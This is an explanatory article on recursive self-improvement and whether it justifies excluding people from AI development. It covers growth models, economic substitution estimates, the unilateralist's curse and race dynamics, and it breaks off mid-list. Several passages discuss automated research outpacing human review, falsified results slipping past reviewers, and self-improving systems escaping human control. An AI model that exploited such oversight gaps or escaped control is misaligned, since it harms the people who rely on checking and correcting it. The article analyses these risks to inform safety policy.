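# Recursive self-improvement as a reason to exclude scientists and limit who can take part in AI development

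## What recursive self-improvement is and what it means to take part in AI development

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds a better one, with people doing little or none of the work. No AI developer had reported reaching that point by the autumn of 2026. But frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models, already have their models do much of the work of making the next ones, and several intend to hand over most of the rest. The possibility that AI will soon build itself raises practical questions about who should take part in building it and whether anyone has good reason to shut most people out.

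### From Good's machine to the current use of the term

The idea is much older than the technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists as a forerunner a 1951 remark by the mathematician Alan Turing that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough"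 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good expected that the best intellectual work before the machine arrived would come from people and computers in very close partnership. He also gave half a sentence to the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

Good's machine is better than people at everything, so it is also better at designing machines. The current debate rests on a weaker assumption, that an AI system could take over AI research and build its successor while it was still poor at running a hospital or a chemistry laboratory.

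Recursive self-improvement requires a system that gets better at improving itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of self-improvement that isn't recursive, a program that makes other programs run faster. When applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Yampolskiy would count engineering a faster type of memory as recursive improvement, but not buying more memory. He also distinguishes a direct form, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from an indirect form, in which human scientists and software work on the next version together. He places ordinary computer science, with its steadily improving tools, near the indirect form.

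Much of the confusion in current usage comes from conflating those two forms. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the same term to "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and by that standard the process has already begun. By September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI no longer spelled out the abbreviation RSI.

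Academics also use the term loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers on self-improving systems and found that nearly all study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better as measured by a fixed, external test. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard of improvement, hardly appears outside theory.

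The strict sense of recursive self-improvement is the one that matters for who takes part in AI development, because a tool that makes a researcher four times faster does not replace the researcher.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, falls between the tool and the closed loop. Partial automation exists. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which it describes as still working under human supervision. The loop is closed only when AI research is fully automated and no step needs a human.

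### Why a closed loop need not explode

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems.

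Whether this runs away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Write $A$ for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the amount of effective research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much additional progress comes from additional labour, and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. Under full automation the labour is software, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each round of improvement therefore comes faster than the last if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, but progress slows down if $r$ is below 1, even though machines do all of the research.

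Chan and colleagues take central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress reaches ten times today's pace within roughly a year and a half. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three subfields the margin of error extends well below 1. They measure research labour by counting paper authors, and they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which probably inflates them. The calculation also ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments.

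So the loop could close without an explosion. An explosion may also be possible without the loop closing, since the definition doesn't require that people have left. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research sets off explosive growth while some tasks remain unautomated.

### The making of a frontier model

Recursive self-improvement would require AI to take over the tasks involved in AI research. The research group Epoch AI has listed these tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It made the list because the US government's standard catalogue of occupations describes the tasks too vaguely to track them. OpenAI now uses the list to classify the work of its coding agents (models that write and run code on their own).

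Work on a model starts with deciding what to try and how much computing power to give each attempt, and people still make these decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output between January and August 2026. That is weak evidence on its own, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but Favaro and Clark also say the gap between Claude and skilled people is widest in choosing goals.

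Next, someone has to turn a direction into an experiment by deciding what to change in the training, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. People and AI now share this work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people picked the problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude agents then designed every experiment.

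AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing. Agents also help monitor training runs, which can last three months or more, and find the faults that stop them. Agents still need human help. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

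Someone must then decide which results to trust. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. A person may review each change (human in the loop). An automatic signal, such as a test suite, may evaluate the changes while people audit the outcome and control what is deployed (human on the loop). Or the system may generate, approve and apply its own changes without human review (closed loop). Most published research has a human on the loop. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change, but human review has still become a bottleneck because the models produce code faster than people can read it.

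The last step is deciding what to do with the finished model. OpenAI reports that people make this decision, along with decisions to scale up or pause. Public release is one option, but it usually comes after internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases that model. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the systems relevant to self-improvement internally, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it. The decision that started a self-improving loop would most likely be an internal one.

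### Three futures

Favaro and Clark sketch three ways in which this could go.

In one scenario, curves that look exponential soon flatten. More data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chip factories and power grids may not keep up. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far kept to its curve. But they are arguing from past trends, and there is the least data on research judgement, the ability most in doubt.

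In another, the gains compound while people set the directions and judge the results. AI does most of the development work, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark believe that current evidence points this way. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the pace of the whole, so the human work would limit progress here. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the whole process would go only ten times faster.

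In the last case, AI systems design and refine their successors. The supply of computing power and the rate at which the systems find efficiencies determine how fast they progress. Favaro and Clark are least sure what happens to safety in this case. The models might solve problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that people could not, or small faults might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. They still expect people to be involved, with most human effort moving to oversight, validation and verification.

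All of this comes from Anthropic, which has a product to sell. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), saw in Anthropic's account "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The three futures are still useful here because they differ in what is left for people to do.

### Five ways of taking part

"Taking part in AI development" can mean at least five different things.

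- Doing the research: contributing the ideas, experiments or code that go into a frontier model. An OpenAI researcher who designs a change to the training method and directs agents to test it does this.
- Using the best models for research: having access to the strongest systems as tools for one's own scientific work. A university group does this when it pays for a developer's top model and has it run machine-learning experiments. The limits that Anthropic set in 2026 on using Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development bear on this role.
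- Seeing the methods: knowing how a developer trains and tests its models. An academic who reads a developer's technical report gets a partial view. Chen and colleagues, with their 1,250 papers in hand, note that they could observe practice inside the frontier laboratories only through what the laboratories publish.
- Checking the systems: examining models, and a developer's claims about them, for danger. When the people who do this do not answer to the developer, it is outside oversight. The evaluation group METR (2026), for instance, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.
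- Having a say in whether to proceed: influencing the decision to train, deploy, slow down or stop. A legislator who votes on safety conditions for further development has such a say. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making "broader stakeholder input" one of those conditions, and OpenAI has written that whether and how to go on must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

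A person can lose one of these roles and keep another. METR's reviewers found fault with Anthropic's reasoning about Claude without having built the model. An engineer at a frontier developer may write training code but have no vote on what the company releases. A paying customer can use the best public model without learning how its developer made it, and a voter may have some say over AI development as a whole without holding any of the other roles.

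These roles depend on one another, though. METR's review used non-public material from Anthropic, and AI companies have given METR access to models and free use of them for its evaluations and research. Without this material and access, a reviewer has only the developer's published account and the public version of the model. A rule that restricts access to the methods or the best models may therefore weaken outside review too, even unintentionally. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

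Recursive self-improvement is the basis of two arguments for limiting who can take part in AI development. The irrelevance argument is that AI systems will soon do AI research so much better than people that human contributions will become negligible, so the world loses little if most researchers take no part in it. The danger argument is that each additional participant with access to self-improving AI raises the risk that someone will misuse it or lose control of it, so only a few should have that access.

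## The argument that human researchers will stop mattering

The irrelevance argument starts from a forecast about technology and ends with a conclusion about who may take part. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI systems will do every step of AI research.
2. They will do so soon.
3. Human work will then add almost nothing to the research.
4. The outcome will then depend on the AI systems and on whoever holds them.
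5. Including people in AI development has costs.
6. Therefore, developers and governments may leave most people out.

This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the writers discussed below states all of it or draws its conclusion. Well-known people hold the first two premises, and some hold versions of the next two.

### Who holds the premises

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research will involve no humans by the end of that year. Lermen (2026) cites both forecasts in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* and notes that they come from commercial laboratories. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball expected each frontier developer's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to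 tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

These forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, whereas premise 1 is about what it will actually do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A developer could reach that point and still employ people because regulation required it or organisations change slowly.

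The best support for premise 3 is a calculation by Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Clark. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers now employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models.

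In June 2026, Anthropic quoted an anonymous employee as saying that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". The employee also described days when everything breaks and they can't say why.

Premise 4 also has supporters. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build smarter AI. Chan and colleagues worry that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest.

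Premise 5 belongs mainly to the danger argument, and no one named here defends the conclusion. The closest depiction of it is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which a fictional developer restricts knowledge of its new model's full capabilities to an "elite silo" of staff, executives and a few dozen officials. But the developer's stated reason is that the model is dangerous, and it keeps its human engineers because they have skills that the AI lacks. Danger was also closer to the motive in the real case. The passage of the Claude Fable 5 system card that Willison reproduces justifies the limits on frontier AI development by the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, and doesn't mention human irrelevance.

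Chan and colleagues take the early premises very seriously, but they recommend nearly the opposite of exclusion. They want governments to require more reporting from frontier developers and to consider placing independent auditors inside some of them.

### What it would cost to lose half the researchers

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the mere size of the automated workforce. It depends on how human and AI labour combine.

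Suppose that AI can do everything a researcher does. Then an AI researcher can take any person's place, the two kinds of labour are perfect substitutes, and total research labour $R$ is their sum:

$$R = L + X$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers and $X$ is the amount of AI labour, counted in human equivalents. A developer with 1,000 researchers and AI equivalent to 99,000 more has a total of 100,000. If 500 people leave, the total falls by 0.5%, to 99,500. If the AI were equivalent to 2 million researchers, the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range, the same departures would reduce the total by about 0.025%.

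This is the arithmetic behind the irrelevance argument, and it is correct if its assumption holds. Each person still adds one researcher's worth of labour, but that labour is a smaller share of the total.

Now suppose that 5% of the work still needs people and that AI does the rest instantly. A project that used to take 1,000 people 100 days now takes them five. Research is 20 times faster than before, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law. With 500 people, the project takes ten days, and research is only 10 times faster. Losing those 500 people therefore halves the speed of research, compared with a reduction of 0.5% in the first case.

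Economists describe the cases between these with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs that work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, have a $\sigma$ of 0, and perfect substitutes have an infinite $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other, while if $\sigma$ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

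Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of AI research as a large collection of tasks. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1, says how far extra output on one task makes up for a shortfall on another. While the human-only tasks hold research back, its capacity is

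$$R=\left(\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\rho = 1 - 1/\sigma$. The fractions $X/\alpha$ and $L/(1-\alpha)$ measure how thickly each kind of labour is spread over its own tasks. However large $X$ becomes, capacity can never exceed

$$L(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

If 5% of the work is left to people and $\sigma = 0$, the ceiling is $20L$, as in the example. If $\sigma$ is 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, the ceiling is about $2{,}170L$. In both cases the ceiling is proportional to the number of people, so once there is enough AI labour to bring research near the ceiling, halving the number of people roughly halves the research.

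Putting the 1,000 people and the AI worth 99,000 into the model gives these results:

| Share of the work AI can do | Capacity with 1,000 people | Capacity with 500 people | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100,000 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| 95%, with $\sigma = 0.61$ | about 90,600 | about 81,100 | about 10% |
| 95%, with $\sigma = 0$ | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle row people are 1% of the workforce by headcount, and losing half of them costs a tenth of the research.

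The simple sum can hold without full automation. In Tadepalli's model it applies once $\alpha$ reaches $X/(L+X)$, because there are then enough people to cover the human-only tasks. For this developer the threshold is 99%, but it rises as the number of people falls. If AI can do exactly 99% of the work, 1,000 people are just enough for the remaining 1%, and dismissing 500 of them brings the bottleneck back. The 0.5% loss is correct only if AI can do about 99.5% of the work or more.

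A larger automated workforce makes the condition stricter. With AI worth 2 million researchers working beside the same 1,000 people, AI would have to do 99.95% of the work before the simple sum applied. So the number of AI researchers alone doesn't show that people no longer matter. If some small, fixed share of the work still needs people, adding more AI makes them scarcer and each of them more valuable.

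*AI 2027* describes a developer that runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. In this scenario, algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, partly because the model's judgement about which research to pursue lags behind its coding.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that the share of work only people can do won't stay fixed. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Starting from 5%, three doublings would leave about 0.3%. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that would take about 13 months. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. In 80% of them, the supply of AI labour limited long-run progress more than the tasks left to people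 did. If so, the human contribution dwindles towards nothing, and premise 3 is roughly true.

That result deserves some weight, but it rests on a strong assumption. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and assumes that an AI system able to do month-long tasks can do every shorter one. He uses 96 software and research tasks with known human completion times to estimate how research work divides into long and short tasks. A good researcher may need only ten minutes to choose which experiment deserves a month of computing power, and the model does not show that an AI system able to run the experiment will also choose well.

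Anthropic's June report argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between is incremental, and that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. That may be right, but the report also considers what happens if AI never acquires it, and concludes that each researcher would then direct far more work than before. In that case, automation would make the remaining researchers matter more.

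Simple addition also assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. Tadepalli points out that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to a count of 20 million AI researchers, which would be equivalent to 20 million human researchers only if the AI can already do the hardest parts of the job.

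### What economists have estimated

The published estimates of $\sigma$ mostly concern substitution between computing power and labour, so they don't settle how well AI can replace people in AI research.

Some of the figures are assumptions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set the elasticity between computing power and scientists at 1, then tested whether its results would hold if scientists were harder to replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gave thinking work a weight of 0.7 in research generally because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending, though the paper acknowledges that thinking work and human labour differ. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and he allows a range of 0 to 0.83.

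Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to see how each company changed its mix of computing power and staff as the price of computing fell relative to wages. If companies respond by buying much more computing power per employee, the two are easy to substitute for each other.

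That test gave an estimate of 2.58 for $\sigma$, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes. But frontier models grow every year, so an experiment at close to full size needs more computing power every year too. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of such experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

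The data aren't good enough to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their staff counts include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Neither number bears directly on premise 3. Whitfill and Wu ask what happens after the invention of an AI that perfectly substitutes for human researchers, so they add its labour to the human total. They therefore assume what the irrelevance argument needs to establish. The lower estimate matters indirectly. If experiments are the scarce input, an extra researcher, whether human or AI, adds little, and much depends on picking the right experiments. *Atria Dawn* (2026) says people remain hard to replace because they "help determine which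 experiments are worth conducting".

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could get better evidence by randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams receive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A useful test of premise 3 would vary the number of people while holding AI labour fixed. Confidence in premise 3 also requires confidence about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of the group describe this effect as the most uncertain link in the whole chain.

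### Why irrelevance alone cannot justify exclusion

Grant premises 1 to 4 anyway, in their strongest form. It still doesn't follow that anyone should be shut out.

Let $V_{in}$ be the value of the outcome if many people take part and $V_{out}$ its value if most are excluded. Let $C$ stand for any cost of including them that the outcome doesn't already reflect, such as their pay. Including them is better when

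$$V_{in} - V_{out} > C$$

and excluding them is better when the inequality runs the other way. If people make no difference to the outcome, then $V_{in} = V_{out}$ and the left side is zero. Their inclusion does no harm, and their exclusion gains nothing. With $C$ also at zero there is no reason to prefer either policy. Exclusion comes out ahead only if $C$ is positive, and nothing in the first four premises says that it is.

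If human researchers do make a difference, excluding them might prevent harm, or it might lose good ideas or leave a serious fault undiscovered. It is reasonable to ask which is more likely, but anyone who asks is no longer assuming that human researchers don't matter.

So the conclusion depends on premise 5, which needs its own evidence. The choice of downside matters because some downsides are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument.

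Ball notes that AI laboratories routinely offer top researchers pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If such a researcher added only a thousandth of a per cent to research output, a company would have good reason to save the money by not making the offer. But that is a reason to hire fewer people, and the exclusion at issue goes well beyond hiring. A university group that pays for a developer's model, or an academic who reads its technical report, draws no salary from the developer, so excluding them would not save it any pay.

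The claim that human researchers will stop mattering fits badly with the claim that they are dangerous, because someone who might leak or misuse a model can change the outcome, perhaps enormously. A defender can consistently make the weaker claim that most people would add no useful research, while some of them might do great damage. But the reason for exclusion is then the damage. Having nothing to contribute is no reason to exclude a harmless outsider, and a brilliant researcher who can't be trusted with a model is still a danger.

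Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and requiring a person to approve each step would slow the work further. This delay comes from giving people a veto, which many forms of participation do not involve. Whether the slower pace is a loss depends on what the reviewers catch.

If human researchers stopped mattering, the field would lose little by excluding them. This would strengthen the case for exclusion if someone had shown on other grounds that wide participation is harmful. But the loss would be small only once premise 3 has come true, and excluding researchers before then would deprive the field of work that still matters.

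### Adding no research and having no effect

Premise 3 is about research output, and premise 4 is about the outcome of the research. Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3, because a person can contribute nothing to the research and still affect its outcome.

One example comes from Ball's account of life inside a frontier developer, where somebody has to divide scarce computing power among competing lines of research. He describes this as a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and thinks it is much harder to automate than coding. A manager who moves computing power from a larger training run to a safety project changes the model the company ends up with, without writing any code or running an experiment.

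*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives scientists in general a similar position, as "principals" who take responsibility for the actions of AI delegates. That role requires access to the delegates and the computing power they run on, and this access is very unequal across institutions. Cutting off a scientist's access would therefore take away influence that the scientist would otherwise have kept after automation.

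People can also affect the outcome by noticing that something is wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that researchers who are unaware of what AI has produced are less likely to spot misaligned output. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would generate about a trillion tokens a day, and that a thousand people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. People's influence does not depend only on how much of the output they read, because a reader who finds one falsified result can stop a deployment if the developer or the law has given them the power to do so.

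People's future ability to find problems in AI research depends partly on whether they stay involved now. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Excluding researchers would speed up that loss, and supporters of exclusion could then cite the researchers' lack of skill as proof that they had never mattered.

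Premise 4 is circular in the same way. Under this premise, the outcome will depend on the systems and on "whoever holds them". Those holders are people, so human choices would still matter, but most people wouldn't be in a position to make them. That may well be true of a researcher whom a developer has denied access to the best models. But the researcher lacks influence because of the denial, so the lack of influence can't justify it.

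Premise 3 does not affect the case for including some participants, such as legislators and voters. They have never added to the output of AI research. They have a claim to a say in whether it proceeds because they will live with the results, and that stays true however much of the research AI does.

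## The argument that fewer participants make self-improving AI safer

Someone involved in AI development might start a self-improving system that nobody can control. The argument for limiting participation assumes that such a system could do irreversible harm and that one careless or malicious participant would be enough to start it, so the risk grows with the number of participants who have the means. It also assumes that keeping people out reduces that number without creating greater dangers. If these assumptions hold, as few people as possible should have access. Most of the objections concern the last assumption.

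### From open AI to "less open"

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted many people to have powerful AI so that no single company would control it. Altman argued that many AIs would "stop the occasional bad actors". Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

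Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build a lead long enough to finish the tests. Publishing the research destroys that lead and lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. Dr. Good's team works out the principles, publishes them and holds off on building anything, while Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them.

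The essay's argument assumes a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that goes from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in a month. He conceded that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the main worry is then who owns the AI. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress takes about a year and a half to reach ten times today's pace, which is slower than Alexander's scenario but still fast enough to leave less time for safety testing. On the separate question of power, Alexander judged that rule by one company would be a far smaller evil than extinction.

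On 2 January 2016, soon after the essay appeared, a correspondent sent it to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, answered within the hour. Sutskever accepted that, in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The full thread appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

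OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its legal dispute with Musk, as evidence that he had never expected the company to give away its most advanced AI. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's founders had therefore privately agreed, within a month of its launch, that its openness was temporary.

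Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness and that many feared concentrating the power to create advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) gave the fullest early analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He worried mainly that openness would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. Suppose a developer needs six more months to install and test its controls after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months, but one with a month's lead could do so only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same goes for any safety measure that makes the AI slower or less capable.

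Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and AIs that all fail in the same way offer little protection. He still favoured partial openness, with outsiders contributing to a project's safety work and supervising its plans and goals. He argued that developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders might therefore help safety work more than they help the race.

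### The most optimistic actor decides

Alexander's story has a villain, or at least a man who doesn't care. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that well-meaning people can produce the same result. In their model, each of $N$ actors can take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows its true value, $V^*$. Each actor estimates $V^*$ with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, each actor has some probability $p$ of wrongly going ahead, and the probability that at least one of them does so is

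$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

When any one actor can go ahead alone, the actor who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true value of going ahead, $V^*$, is −1, and the errors in the actors' estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would then mistakenly go ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

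Suppose each actor able to start a self-improving AI has a 2% chance per year of starting an unsafe run. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. With 5 such actors, the chance of an unsafe run in a given year is 9.6%, and with 50 it is 64%.

This is the strongest calculation in favor of the danger argument, and it holds up fairly well when its assumptions change. Suppose that shutting out 45 of the 50 developers made the other five more careless, perhaps because fewer people were checking their work. Their individual risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 18% a year before the exclusion did more harm than good. The margin is much smaller when there are few developers to begin with. Going from five to four does more harm than good once the risk from each of the remaining four exceeds about 2.5% a year. The formula therefore gives a strong reason to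 prevent dozens of new developers from appearing, but a weak one for removing one of a handful.

Exclusion is also only a partial solution because risk accumulates over time. Five actors who each run a 2% risk every year reach the same 64% after ten years. Keeping the number of actors low slows this accumulation, but the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to reduce $p$.

The formula also assumes that the actors make mistakes independently. If the 50 actors fell into five blocs, with the members of each bloc relying on the same advice and making the same mistakes, the yearly risk would be 9.6% again. If all 50 always judged alike, it would be 2%.

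Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which requires keeping anyone ignorant. The actors can pool their information, set a higher threshold for acting, or hold a vote and abide by it. Even a rule that only the tallest member may decide would remove the bias. As a historical example, they cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that a large group of American microbiologists agreed to in 1974. It held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Remedies like these reduce the number of independent decisions, and can do so even as more people take part. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

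Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that many unilateral acts now look admirable, which is awkward for their case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive deference to authority may once have offset the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession that many such acts look admirable. For self-improving AI, the historical record is a poor guide in any case, because it can't include a mistake that nobody survived.

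### How methods add new actors

Anything that gives more groups the means to start a run raises $N$. Alexander feared that publication would do this. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* likewise argued that OpenAI's early practice of sharing its results made it easier for other close competitors to appear, "some of whom may not be so committed to AI safety".

Besides papers and code, a developer can release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights remove "the possibility of gatekeeping" and that criminals could use them for hacking or for advice on weapons. Supporters of open weights answer that bad people will get such models anyway, and that good people need them for defence.

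Misusing a finished model is much easier than making it build a better successor, which takes a great deal of computing power. In an early reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. Bostrom likewise thought that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data.

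So a published method adds to $N$ only the groups that already have everything else they need, including the hardware. A rival company or a state might be in that position, but a university scientist with a few dozen processors isn't. Bostrom pointed out that methods published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early secrecy gains little.

### What racing does to precautions

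More competitors can also make each of them less careful, which raises $p$. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$.
- $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions.
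- $s$ is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- $e$ is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

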